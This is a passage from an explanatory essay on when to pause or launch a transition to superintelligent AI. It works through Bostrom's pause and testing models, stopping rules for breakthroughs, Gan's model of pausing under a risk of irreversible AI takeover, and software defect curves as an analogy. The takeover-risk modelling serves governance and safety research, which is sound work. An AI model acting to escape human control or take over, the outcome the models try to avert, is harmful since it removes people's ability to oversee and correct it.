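| Risk when the system arrives | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify a pause |
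|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 2.4% |

Even Phase 1's ordinary progress justifies a pause when the risk is 50%, but when the risk is 10% or less, only progress like that of the burst does. The advice to pause for a few months before deploying a fairly safe system therefore depends on the burst occurring.

The short pause for a dangerous system also depends on the burst of progress. In Bostrom's version, which has steady progress of 10% a year and otherwise identical assumptions, the best wait at an initial risk of 50% is 8.4 years. With the burst, and the same 10% a year in the slow phases, the planner reaches a similar risk of about 20% after 4.1 years.

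The case for hurrying and then pausing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends most on the burst of progress after the system arrives. If progress were equally fast before and after arrival, only the total time would matter. A planner whose best date was 8.4 years away would gain nothing by building the system in two years and pausing for the other 6.4. Hurrying would help only if the system would otherwise arrive after the best date.

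The advice also assumes that someone can enforce the pause. The table below shows expected value in discounted years of life at today's quality, for an initial risk of 50% and a slow phase of up to five years at 5% a year. It uses Bostrom's assumptions without risk aversion.

| Arrival of the system | No pause | Pause of 3.6 months | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32.6 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
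| In 5 years | 34.7 | 40.1 | 42.1 |

Hurrying is better with either pause but worse without one. If the only possible outcomes are the full pause and no pause, and the chance of holding the pause doesn't depend on the arrival date, hurrying is better when that chance is above about 35%. But racing to build the system might make a pause harder to hold. If a planner who took the full five years were certain to pause, a planner who hurried would need at least a 70% chance of holding the pause to make hurrying better.

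Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead. That might be long enough for Phase 2a, which provides most of the benefit in the table, but probably not for the whole 1.3 years. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but he thinks either would be more likely to outlast its usefulness.

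The model also assumes that the burst is equally strong no matter how little work came before it. But researchers use Phase 1 to develop the techniques they would later try on the real system, so a team that skipped those years might learn less from the system when it arrived. In the example above, the burst cuts the risk by 48%. If skipping five years of preparation lowered that figure below about 35%, the planner would do better to spend the five years preparing and then pause.

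## Threshold curves and waiting for a visible result

On a step curve, the transition risk stays at r₀ until a breakthrough at date T, then drops permanently to r₁. The examples below assume that the risk drops from 50% to 5%, that the loss from waiting, D, is 2.5% a year, and that only a good outcome has value.

### A breakthrough on a known date

The success probability doesn't change before T or after it, so the proportional gain in success is zero at every date except T itself, where the probability jumps. The gain therefore never equals D, and the first-order condition has no solution. Only two dates can be best. Any date before T carries the same risk as going now, and any date after T carries the same risk as going at T, each with extra waiting. Going now is worth 1 − r₀ and going at T is worth e^(−DT)(1 − r₁), so waiting is better if

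DT < ln[(1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)]

If the risk falls from 50% to 5%, the right side is 0.642, and the planner should wait for any T under about 25.7 years. The limit is 6.9 years if the risk starts at 20% and 2.2 years if it starts at 10%. These limits equal the longest worthwhile delay on a curve with a floor of r₁.

The worst mistake is to wait almost until T and then make the transition. If T is 15 years away, waiting for it is worth 0.65 and going now is worth 0.50, but going in year 14 is worth only 0.35.

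If the date slips, the planner should compare the new remaining wait with 25.7 years and ignore the years already waited, which are lost either way. A planner who always believes the breakthrough is 15 years away will therefore wait forever. That belief is reasonable only if the slips give no evidence of how hard the problem is.

### A breakthrough nobody can see

Suppose instead that the breakthrough arrives at a constant rate k, so that the chance it hasn't come by date t is e^(−kt). Suppose also that the planner can't tell whether it has come, perhaps because nobody can verify that a new safeguard works. The expected risk at date t is then

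r₁ + (r₀ − r₁)e^(−kt)

This is the exponential fall to a floor, with r₁ as the floor, so the earlier formulas give the best date. If k is 10% a year, the planner should make the transition after about 8.6 years, at an expected risk of 24% and a value of about 0.61.

The 24% risk is an average of two cases. By that date there is a 58% chance that the breakthrough has come and the risk is 5%, and a 42% chance that it hasn't and the risk is still 50%.

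The expected curve depends on the planner's beliefs about when the breakthrough will arrive. If F(t) is the chance that it has come by date t, the expected success probability is 1 − r₀ + (r₀ − r₁)F(t). The S-shaped risk curve in the previous section's worked example, which fell from 50% to 5% around year 15, is also the expected curve for a planner who anticipates a single breakthrough at about that time but can't see when it arrives.

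### Watching for the breakthrough

If the planner can see the breakthrough when it arrives, the best plan is a rule instead of a date. Over a short period, waiting brings a chance k per year of raising the success probability from 1 − r₀ to 1 − r₁, and it loses D(1 − r₀) per year. The planner should wait if

k(r₀ − r₁) > D(1 − r₀)

In the example, waiting gains 4.5 points a year and loses 1.25. At a constant arrival rate, a planner who has seen no breakthrough faces the same choice as on the first day, so if waiting was right then, it is still right. The wait has a 14% chance of lasting more than 20 years, and even then the planner should keep waiting.

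The value of this rule is the success probability after the breakthrough, reduced for the expected wait:

(1 − r₁) × k/(k + D)

With k at 10%, this is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the best fixed date. Going as soon as the breakthrough appears, or at 8.6 years if it hasn't, raises the value to 0.67. The rest of the gain comes from continuing to wait after 8.6 years.

| Arrival rate, k | Average wait for the breakthrough | Best fixed date if invisible | Value of that date | Value of the best rule if visible |
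|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50 years | Now | 0.50 | 0.50 (go now) |
| 5% | 20 years | 7.0 years | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 10 years | 8.6 years | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 5 years | 7.3 years | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 2 years | 4.6 years | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Whenever some wait is worthwhile, the value of the rule equals the success probability at the best fixed date. Committing to that date in advance is worth the same probability multiplied by e^(−Dt*), where t* is the length of the wait. Being able to see the breakthrough therefore adds exactly as much value as removing the factor e^(−Dt*) from the fixed wait would.

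If the breakthrough has a constant arrival rate, being able to see it happen doesn't affect whether the planner should start waiting, because the condition above is the same as the one for a curve with a floor. It affects only when the wait ends. If the breakthrough is expected around year 15, visibility can also change whether to start. In the S-shaped example, a planner who can't see the breakthrough should go now if D is above about 3.2% a year. Visibility raises that threshold to about 4.3%. At a D of 2.5%, it raises the value of waiting from 0.57 to 0.65.

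Uncertainty about when a visible breakthrough will arrive can make waiting more attractive. Each further year of waiting reduces the value by less than the year before, so the gain from an early arrival is larger than the loss from an equally late one. A breakthrough that arrives after ten years on average is worth 0.76, and one that arrives in exactly ten years is worth 0.74. The longest average wait worth accepting is 36 years, compared with 25.7 years when the date is known.

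The rule also requires the planner to recognise a real breakthrough. Suppose researchers announce breakthroughs at a rate of 10% a year, but only half of the announcements are correct, so real breakthroughs arrive at 5% a year. If the planner launches after the first announcement, the expected risk at launch is 27.5% and the rule is worth 0.58. That is better than the 0.53 available with no announcements, but worse than the 0.63 if only the real breakthroughs were announced. If fewer than 28% of the announcements were correct, the planner should launch at once rather than wait.

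### When to give up

The condition for waiting can stop holding if the arrival rate falls as time passes without success. For a planner who can see the breakthrough, the arrival rate at date t is the ordinary hazard rate, f/(1 − F). A planner who can't see it should use the reversed hazard rate, f/F, even if both planners have the same beliefs about the arrival date.

If the hazard rate never rises, the planner can decide by looking one moment ahead, as on a log-concave curve. Ross (1969) called this "infinitesimal look ahead" and gave conditions under which it is optimal. A problem is *monotone* if, once going is at least as good as waiting one more step, it stays at least as good. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that looking one step ahead is optimal for monotone problems, with some extra conditions if there is no final date.

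In the example, the planner should stop waiting for a breakthrough when the hazard rate falls below D(1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁), or about 2.8% a year. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with breakthroughs arriving at 20% a year, or impossible. The average rate is initially 10%, as before. Each year without a breakthrough makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. After 9.1 years without one, the chance that the problem is easy has fallen to 14% and the hazard rate to 2.8%, so the planner should make the transition, at a risk of 50%.

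The planner has a 58% chance of giving up in this way, and the plan is worth 0.60, far less than the 0.76 available when the rate is certain to be 10%. If the breakthrough is invisible, the best fixed date is 5.1 years, which is worth 0.57, so watching for the breakthrough adds only 0.03. Never giving up is worth 0.42, less than going now.

The possibility that the problem is hard doesn't always produce a giving-up date. If the hard version yields a breakthrough at 3% a year, the hazard rate never falls below 2.8% and the planner should wait as long as it takes. If the hard version yields one at 2% a year and the easy version at 18%, the planner should give up after 18.6 years. The date also depends on the planner's values. In the original case, where the problem is either easy or impossible, a planner who counts only humanity's survival and loses 0.1% a year should give up after 26 years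 instead of nine.

When the hazard rate is rising, looking only one moment ahead fails, as it did on the S-shaped curve. Once the rate is above the limit, the planner has no reason to give up, because the prospects keep improving until the breakthrough comes.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can spend resources to think of a new approach, which may be valid or flawed, and who divides a fixed effort among the approaches found so far. Work on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a rate that depends on whether the whole problem is easy or hard, so failure could mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. If the researcher knows the difficulty, the best strategy is never to return to an abandoned approach. If not, the best strategy is to alternate between new and old approaches, working longer on existing ones before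 trying each new one.

Wu assumes that the problem is always worth pursuing, so his model has no giving-up date, but it helps explain where one comes from. If the difficulty is known, a researcher starting a fresh approach is in the same position as when starting the last one, so the new approach is worth starting if the last one was. If the difficulty is uncertain, that doubt carries over from one approach to the next and can eventually make further waiting a mistake. A planner should therefore treat ten failures of one method as much weaker evidence of difficulty than one failure of each of ten different methods.

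### Progress that depends on conditions

Models with a constant arrival rate also assume that outside conditions don't affect research. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021), in *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs*, dropped that assumption. Their firm can invest in the current technology or wait for a better one, which appears when market conditions first reach a level unknown to the firm. Each time conditions reach a new high without a breakthrough, the firm becomes more pessimistic. Below that high the firm learns nothing, because conditions have already been that good without producing a breakthrough.

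The firm should therefore never settle for the current technology when conditions reach a new record, since the breakthrough may be about to arrive. It should settle only after conditions have fallen far enough below the record, because a recovery would take time and the firm can learn nothing until conditions return to the record. The best decision depends on the history of conditions as well as their present state, whereas under a constant arrival rate the history doesn't matter. The firm also demands a higher return from the current technology than it would if nothing better could appear, and it is more willing to wait if the new technology is cheaper or more valuable.

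A planner might face a similar problem if a safety breakthrough required a research programme of unknown size. While the programme is growing beyond any size tried before, the breakthrough could come at any time. If governments cut the budget well below its peak, the programme only repeats scales that have already failed, and the planner has a stronger reason to stop waiting. The analogy is incomplete because market conditions in the paper also change the value of investing now, while a budget cut doesn't change the risk of an immediate transition.

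Waiting may also be a poor way to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose dangers people discover both by developing it further and by waiting. Development is risky because it can't be undone, so holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves dangerous. But people are impatient, so waiting has a downside too. The paper shows that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn is robust to differences in how firms learn and what they want. It also concludes in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, partly because continued scaling taught researchers a great deal about the technology's benefits and dangers.

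Regulators can't always adapt their rules as they learn more. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator must commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is. To guarantee limits on both danger and delay, it must therefore plan for the lowest productivity that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

### Bostrom's safety tests

Unlike a breakthrough, a test gives information about the risk without changing it. Bostrom adds tests to his multiphase model, starting when a system capable of superintelligence exists. The decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Whatever the starting value, safety work reduces it on the multiphase schedule.

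A new test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by 20% since the last test. If the risk at that moment is r, the system fails with probability r and otherwise passes. The decision-maker then uses the result to update the probabilities of the seven starting values by Bayes' rule. On the schedule with a slow phase of 5% a year, the first three tests come after about two months, seven months and 1.7 years, and the fourth only after six years.

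Bostrom computes the best policy by *backward induction*, starting at the end of a finite period and moving back in steps of 0.05 years. At each date, and for each possible set of beliefs, the calculation compares launching with waiting, assuming the decision-maker will choose well later. The result is a rule for whether to launch, given any date and set of beliefs. Bostrom compares it with the best single pause for a decision-maker who starts with the same seven possibilities but sees no test results.

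Even a weak test can change beliefs a great deal. Without test results, the expected risk at the time of the second test is 32%. It is 13% if the system has passed both tests and 56% if it has failed both. The chance of two passes is about 49%, and the chance of two failures is about 21%. A few tests are much less useful for distinguishing between moderate risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten.

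Bostrom finds that testing can shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on the results. In most cases the expected delay is short but above zero. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the decision-maker typically launches within a year or two. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, sometimes because the launch comes sooner on average and sometimes because the risk at launch is lower.

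The tests could not make the best policy worse, because they carry no penalty in the model and a decision-maker could always ignore them and follow the best fixed pause. Bostrom reports that the gain from testing is small in percentage terms, which he attributes mainly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. His model also leaves out using test results to direct later safety work, which could make the tests more valuable.

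The gain from testing depends on decision-makers responding to the results, and Bostrom says it matters whether they are willing and able to do so. Most of the benefit may come from the response to bad news. With his 3% discount rate, a later life twice as good and a slow phase of 5% a year, but without risk aversion, the best pause with no tests is 1.3 years. After two passes, a planner who ignored later tests would launch at 1.1 years, which is worth only about 0.01 more discounted years of life at today's quality than launching at 1.3 years. After two failures, the same planner would wait until about year 5.4, which is worth 1.1 more of these discounted years than launching at 1.3 years, a gain of 3%. A developer who launched early after good results but refused to wait after bad ones would lose nearly all the benefit of testing.

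## When the danger is spread over months or years

So far, the planner has faced all of the transition's danger on a single date. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might instead arrive through many gradual advances and deployments, and expects the same considerations to apply. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models a drawn-out transition. At full speed, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, can happen at any point on the way. The planner decides whether, when and for how long to pause development.

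The model has both a state hazard, which builds up with each month of operation, and a step hazard, which builds up with each unit of capability gained. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both hazards at every later stage:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

Adding 0.69 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) halves all the danger still to come. During a pause, the speed of progress is zero, so only the state hazard remains while safety research continues.

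The monthly hazards add up to a *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. H can exceed 1, and an H of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

### When another month is worth taking

Suppose that after a pause, development resumes at the pace it would have had without one. Let m be the knowledge that a month of pause adds, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the hazard per month of standing still with the current system. A very short pause of δ months has two effects:

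1. People spend δ more months exposed to the current system, which adds wδ to the cumulative hazard.
2. Researchers add mδ of knowledge, which reduces all later hazard by that proportion and so removes mδA.

The net saving is (mA − w)δ, so a month of delay is worth taking if

mA > w

This is the single-date rule in another form. The chance of getting through all the remaining danger is s = e^(−A), so ln s = −A. During a pause, A shrinks at the proportional rate m, so ln s rises at the rate mA. The proportional gain in success, s′/s, is therefore mA, and w takes the place of the background hazard. Unlike the danger from asteroids or heart disease, w comes from the technology itself, and safety research reduces it.

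Other dangers and impatience are still reasons not to wait, so a planner who cares about them should use mA > w + D. Gan leaves D out and limits delay with a deadline instead.

The rate m is how fast research reduces the later hazard, and the probability of catastrophe falls more slowly. If A is 1.386 and m is 0.086, a month's research removes about 8.3% of the later hazard but lowers the probability only from 75% to 72%, a proportional fall of 4%. The two rates are nearly equal when the risk is small.

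### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

The main numbers in Gan's scenario come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. One proposal is for independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to cap it. In the group's example, assessors estimate that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the cap lowers that chance to around 40%. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast the transition would go and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

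Gan used them to fit the model, simplifying the risk cap to a 12-month pause at the start with the developer's computing power frozen. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, and that the state hazard makes up half of the danger at every stage. Those assumptions give a w of 0.00235 a month at the start, and the pause then ends at 40% if m is 0.086 a month.

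With these numbers, mA is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119. Subtracting w leaves a saving of 0.117 in cumulative hazard for a month's pause at the start. Twelve months save less than twelve times as much, because later months of research work on hazard that earlier months have already reduced. The exact saving from a pause of δ months is

(mA − w) × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m

For 12 months the second factor is 7.48, so the saving is 0.117 × 7.48 = 0.875. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 60%. The saving equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two chances, ln(0.60/0.25) = 0.875.

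That agreement shows only that the arithmetic is right. Gan chose m so that the pause would produce the 40%, so the calculation isn't evidence that a real 12-month pause would nearly halve the risk.

Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 25% and the pause cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as before, the remaining risk is 10%. A and w then both shrink to about a fifth of their earlier values, so mA still exceeds w, but a month of pause saves only 0.024.

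### How long to pause

In this model, if the first month of a pause is worth taking, so is every later month. The knowledge gained during the pause reduces A and w by the same factor, so mA stays above w however long the pause lasts. Gan shows that when only cumulative hazard matters, the best choice is either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows.

The deadline in the scenario is 12 months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

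Including D makes the best pause finite. The planner should resume after (1/m) ln((mA − w)/D) months, when the cumulative hazard of the whole transition, including the pause, has fallen to (w + D)/m. The table applies this formula to Gan's fitted m, scales A and w to each level of full-speed risk, and assumes no deadline. Each cell gives the best pause at the start and, in brackets, the remaining probability of catastrophe.

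| Risk at full speed | D = 0.1% a year | D = 2.5% | D = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84 months (2.8%) | 47 months (5.0%) | 38 months (7.7%) |
| 25% | 66 months (0.7%) | 29 months (2.9%) | 19 months (5.7%) |
| 5% | 46 months (0.2%) | 8.5 months (2.5%) | No pause (5%) |

In the top two rows, every pause is longer than the 12 months the deadline allows. A planner who accepts those risk levels and the fitted m should therefore use the whole lead, whether the aim is humanity's survival or the lives of existing people. At a full-speed risk of 5%, the choice of D matters again. A planner who counts existing lives should pause for less than nine months, and one who also discounts at 3% a year shouldn't pause at all.

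### Why earlier months are worth more

The value of a pause also depends on when it starts. The next table follows the scenario's full-speed path, using Gan's formulas.

| Month | Hazard still ahead, A | Gain from a month's research, mA | Hazard of standing still, w | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
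| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The net saving turns negative at month 15.9. As the transition proceeds, less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, but w changes more. Stopping at month 16 means living with an already very dangerous system throughout the pause. The full-speed path crosses the upper half of the capability range in about three months, so finishing quickly is safer than stopping there.

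The cutoff depends a little on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. If the computing power normally spent on improving capability goes to safety research, the developer learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing reduces the risk until month 16.7. If all of it goes to serving customers, the developer learns at half speed, and pausing reduces the risk only until month 14.8.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, that slowing down matters most late. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that time is more valuable because more capable AI systems can help with safety research and governance. Gan's benchmark leaves out this help by assuming that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. It also assumes that knowledge gained from early systems applies fully to later ones.

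Gan relaxes both assumptions when comparing 12-month pauses that each move the computing power for capability research into safety research. The risk without a pause is 75% in every case.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts now | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Now | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
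| Triples | All | Now | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Starting at month 2.1 in the third case gains only 0.03 points. The best start moves much later only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Productivity rises with capability, which rises slowly at first, so a month of research at month 9.2 yields only about 22% more than at the start. Knowledge gained then also loses less of its value, because less development remains. Together, these effects mean that research at month 9.2 gives about 39% more protection at later stages than the same research at the start. At month 9.2, w has risen only to about 0.009 a month, so stopping is still fairly safe.

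Even in that case, starting the pause at once gives up only three points of the 48-point reduction in risk. Timing matters more if the transition is slower. In a 36-month version of the scenario with the same two changes, the best start is month 26.1, and waiting until then increases the reduction from 43.8 to 50.0 points.

A limit on monthly danger can require an even later pause. In the fourth case, suppose the hazard may never exceed 0.15 a month, which is about a 14% monthly chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause that starts before month 13.5 doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge to keep the final systems under the limit. If the pause starts after month 15.8, the developer has already exceeded the limit. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which cuts the risk by 43.2 points.

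### Pausing while computing power grows

The condition mA > w assumes that a pause doesn't change the speed of later development. But in the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses and then returns to full effort develops faster than it would have without the pause.

This can make an early pause useful even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that when m is zero, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though the condition fails and so implies that a pause would only add danger. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first system is fairly safe, while passing through the more dangerous stages faster lowers it by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

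The result assumes that the step hazard depends on how much capability the developer gains, not how fast. If a rapid advance is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, catching up after the pause could raise the risk. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, since computing power left unused during an agreement could produce a very fast transition once the agreement ends.

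Unlike an early pause, slowing down throughout makes the developer spend longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. One rule that Gan examines cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, raises the share for safety research from 5% to 25%, and stretches the transition to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. At the fitted productivity of safety research, it lowers the probability by 59 points, and at a quarter of that productivity, by 15. The rule delays development by a year in all three cases, so a regulator who knows only the length of the delay can't tell whether it will reduce the risk.

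### Rivals, compliance and the end of the danger

Gan assumes the developer follows the regulator's rule. In practice the regulator would have to check how companies use their computing power, and safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. The rival appears in the model only as the 12-month deadline, so it can't respond to a pause by speeding up, slowing down or stealing the leader's work.

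Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the transition, for example because the final system is under control and helps make its successors safe. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late would still protect people afterwards, which would strengthen the case for a late pause.

The analysis is an unrefereed working paper from autumn 2026. Gan reports using AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checking the output personally. The formula for the value of a month takes only a few lines to verify, but the dates and percentages depend on the simulations and the borrowed judgments.

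Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competition between developers. Three racing companies pass through the transition in 18 months, with the same 75% risk. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Each company races because arriving first improves its chance of winning the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. A month's delay that is worthwhile for the industry may therefore not be worthwhile for any single company.

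## Estimating the curve

Gan's results depend on a value for research productivity that Gan fitted to someone else's judgment, and any planner who wants a date faces the same difficulty. The planner needs to estimate four things about the curve: today's risk, the proportional gain in success from the next year of preparation, whether progress will speed up later, and the floor. Estimating them in that order helps, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

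### Four estimates

Published estimates often measure something other than the risk of launching today. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI covers a whole century and allows for a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to the risk of launching tomorrow. McAleese estimated the risk of an immediate launch by choosing a value between two figures. The risk might be 90% or more with no safety research, while Ord's 10% assumes a great deal of it. The field had done some work by 2022, so McAleese chose 50%.

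A rough figure is enough to apply the limit on worthwhile delays. With a risk of 5% and a D of 2.5%, the limit is about two years, so the planner can reject a ten-year pause without studying the rest of the curve.

The planner estimates the gain over the next year by assuming that preparation continues. If the gain exceeds D, the planner should wait, because even a short wait is better than going now. If the gain is less than D, the planner should go now only if risk reduction will not speed up later.

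Comparing McAleese's two ways of estimating progress can show whether progress is expected to speed up. The bottom-up method estimates how much one year of research achieves and extrapolates. The top-down method estimates how long the whole problem will take, counting it as solved when the risk falls to about 1 in 1,000. McAleese's two estimates agree, since progress of one percentage point a year from 50% takes about 50 years. If a planner instead expects one point next year but thinks the problem will take 20 years, progress must speed up to average 2.5 points a year. Waiting the full 20 years is then worth about 0.61, compared with 0.50 for going now, even though next year's gain of 2% (one point on 50%) is less than a D of 2.5%.

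To estimate the floor, the planner has to ask how much danger would remain if preparation went on indefinitely. A rough answer is enough when D is large. In the earlier example, with a D of 2.5% and a risk falling by 20% a year, a floor of 10% moved the best date by only seven months. The floor matters more to a planner with a small D, who expects to wait until the curve is nearly flat.

### Fitting curves to software defects

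Software companies face a milder version of this problem and have data for it. Testers find defects, programmers fix them, and the company must decide when the product is good enough to sell. A *software reliability growth model* is a curve for the cumulative number of defects found, m(t), which engineers fit to the test records so far and extend into the future. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on defence systems, places the best-known example among the models that treat failures as random events whose average rate changes over time. Goel and Okumoto published it in 1979:

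m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of defects and b is the rate at which testers find those that remain. Testers find defects fastest at the start and then more slowly, because each repair leaves fewer to find.

Yamada, Ohba and Osaki proposed an S-shaped alternative in 1983:

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

Discoveries begin slowly, speed up until t = 1/b, and then tail off. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) attributes the slow start to testing becoming more efficient with practice. It also describes a related model by Ohba, in which testers can't detect some faults until programmers have removed others.

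In 1980, Okumoto and Goel used the first curve to derive the best release time. Let c₁ be the cost of fixing a defect during testing, c₂ the higher cost of fixing it after release, and c₃ the cost of a unit of testing time. A little more testing saves c₂ − c₁ on each defect it finds, so the company should release when the rate of discovery has fallen to

m′(t) = c₃/(c₂ − c₁)

For the Goel–Okumoto curve, this happens at t = (1/b) ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃], or immediately if that number is negative. Later work adds other costs. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015), for example, includes warranty repairs.

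The rule for a dangerous transition has the same form. Suppose each defect that remains has an independent chance q of being fatal. Under these models, the chance that none is fatal is

s(t) = e^(−q(a − m(t)))

The proportional gain in success is then q × m′(t), and the planner should go when the rate of discovery has fallen to D/q.

The two shapes can lead to very different decisions at the start. Suppose there are 100 defects, each with a 1% chance of being fatal, with a b of 50% a year and a D of 2.5%. Going now has a 37% chance of success on either curve. On the Goel–Okumoto curve, the gain starts at 50% a year and only falls, so the one candidate date is when it reaches D, after 6.0 years, and going then is worth 0.82. On the S-shaped curve, the gain starts at zero, rises past D after about five weeks and falls back to D after 9.0 years, when going is worth 0.75. A planner who looked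 only at the first week of the S-shaped curve would go at once, which is worth 0.37.

### One release at Tandem

Wood (1996) reported in *Software Reliability Growth Models* that the computer maker Tandem tried nine such models on four of its releases. To protect confidential data, Wood scaled the first release's figures to 10,000 hours of testing and 100 defects found. Customers and Tandem's own staff found 34 more defects in the first year of use, so the true total was 134.

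| Test week | Defects found so far | Total predicted by Goel–Okumoto | Total predicted by S-shaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 98 | 71 |
| 12 | 86 | 116 | 82 |
| 14 | 93 | 129 | 91 |
| 17 | 99 | 139 | 99 |
| 20 | 100 | 133 | 102 |

The Goel–Okumoto curve's estimate of total defects was 36 too low halfway through but almost exactly right by the end. In weeks 10 to 14, the S-shaped curve's estimate was lower than the number of defects already found, which was reason enough to drop it for this release.

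An early error of this size changes the release date a lot. Suppose fixing a defect costs $20,000 more after release than before, and 1,000 hours of testing cost $50,000. The company should then release when the rate at which testers find defects falls to 2.5 per 1,000 hours. A Goel–Okumoto curve through the week-10 count, using the total predicted that week, puts the release at about 9,200 hours and predicts that 10 defects will remain. The same calculation in week 20 puts the release at about 14,400 hours. In fact, 34 defects remained after 9,200 hours.

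Wood found that predictions became stable only about 60% of the way through the test period. Before that, even the choice of units could affect them. A week before the estimates for the third release became stable, fitting the curve to hours of testing gave a total of 5,000 defects and fitting it to the percentage of planned hours gave 400, when the correct total was about 100.

For three of the four releases, Wood's final predictions of remaining defects were close to the number found in the first year of use (33 predicted and 34 found, 23 and 20, and 10 and 9). For the second release, Wood predicted 64 and only 8 appeared. Few customers used that release, and the prediction improved once Wood treated it and the third as a single product. Wood had to adjust the data or the method for nearly every release, and concluded that no single procedure worked for all of them.

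### How well early data separate the shapes

*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first test whether failures are becoming rarer. If they are not, fitted curves may give unreasonable results. Otherwise, the engineers fit several curves and choose the one that fits best.

A curve's good fit to past defects is weak evidence that it will predict future ones. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted eight models to 50 sets of defect data. They could fit the Goel–Okumoto curve to 21 of the 22 sets from system testing, and the S-shaped curve of Yamada and colleagues to 20. They then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of each set and predicted the rest. The Goel–Okumoto curve both fitted well and had an average error below 10% in only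 seven of the 22 sets, and the S-shaped curve did so in six.

These counts don't directly measure how often the data favoured the right shape, but they suggest that two-thirds of a record is often too little to identify it. The two best predictors of the eight, an S-shaped curve that levels off and a logarithmic curve that never does, did only a little better than half. So the records could not reliably show whether there was a final total, which is the software version of asking where the floor is.

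### Why a one-time transition is harder

Tandem had dozens of defects per release, a count every week, and four releases to compare with what customers later experienced. Someone planning a one-time transition may have no failures of the relevant kind, because the first one would be the catastrophe. The outcome is also weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. If one forecaster gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and another gave 40%, a success shifts the odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 4/3.

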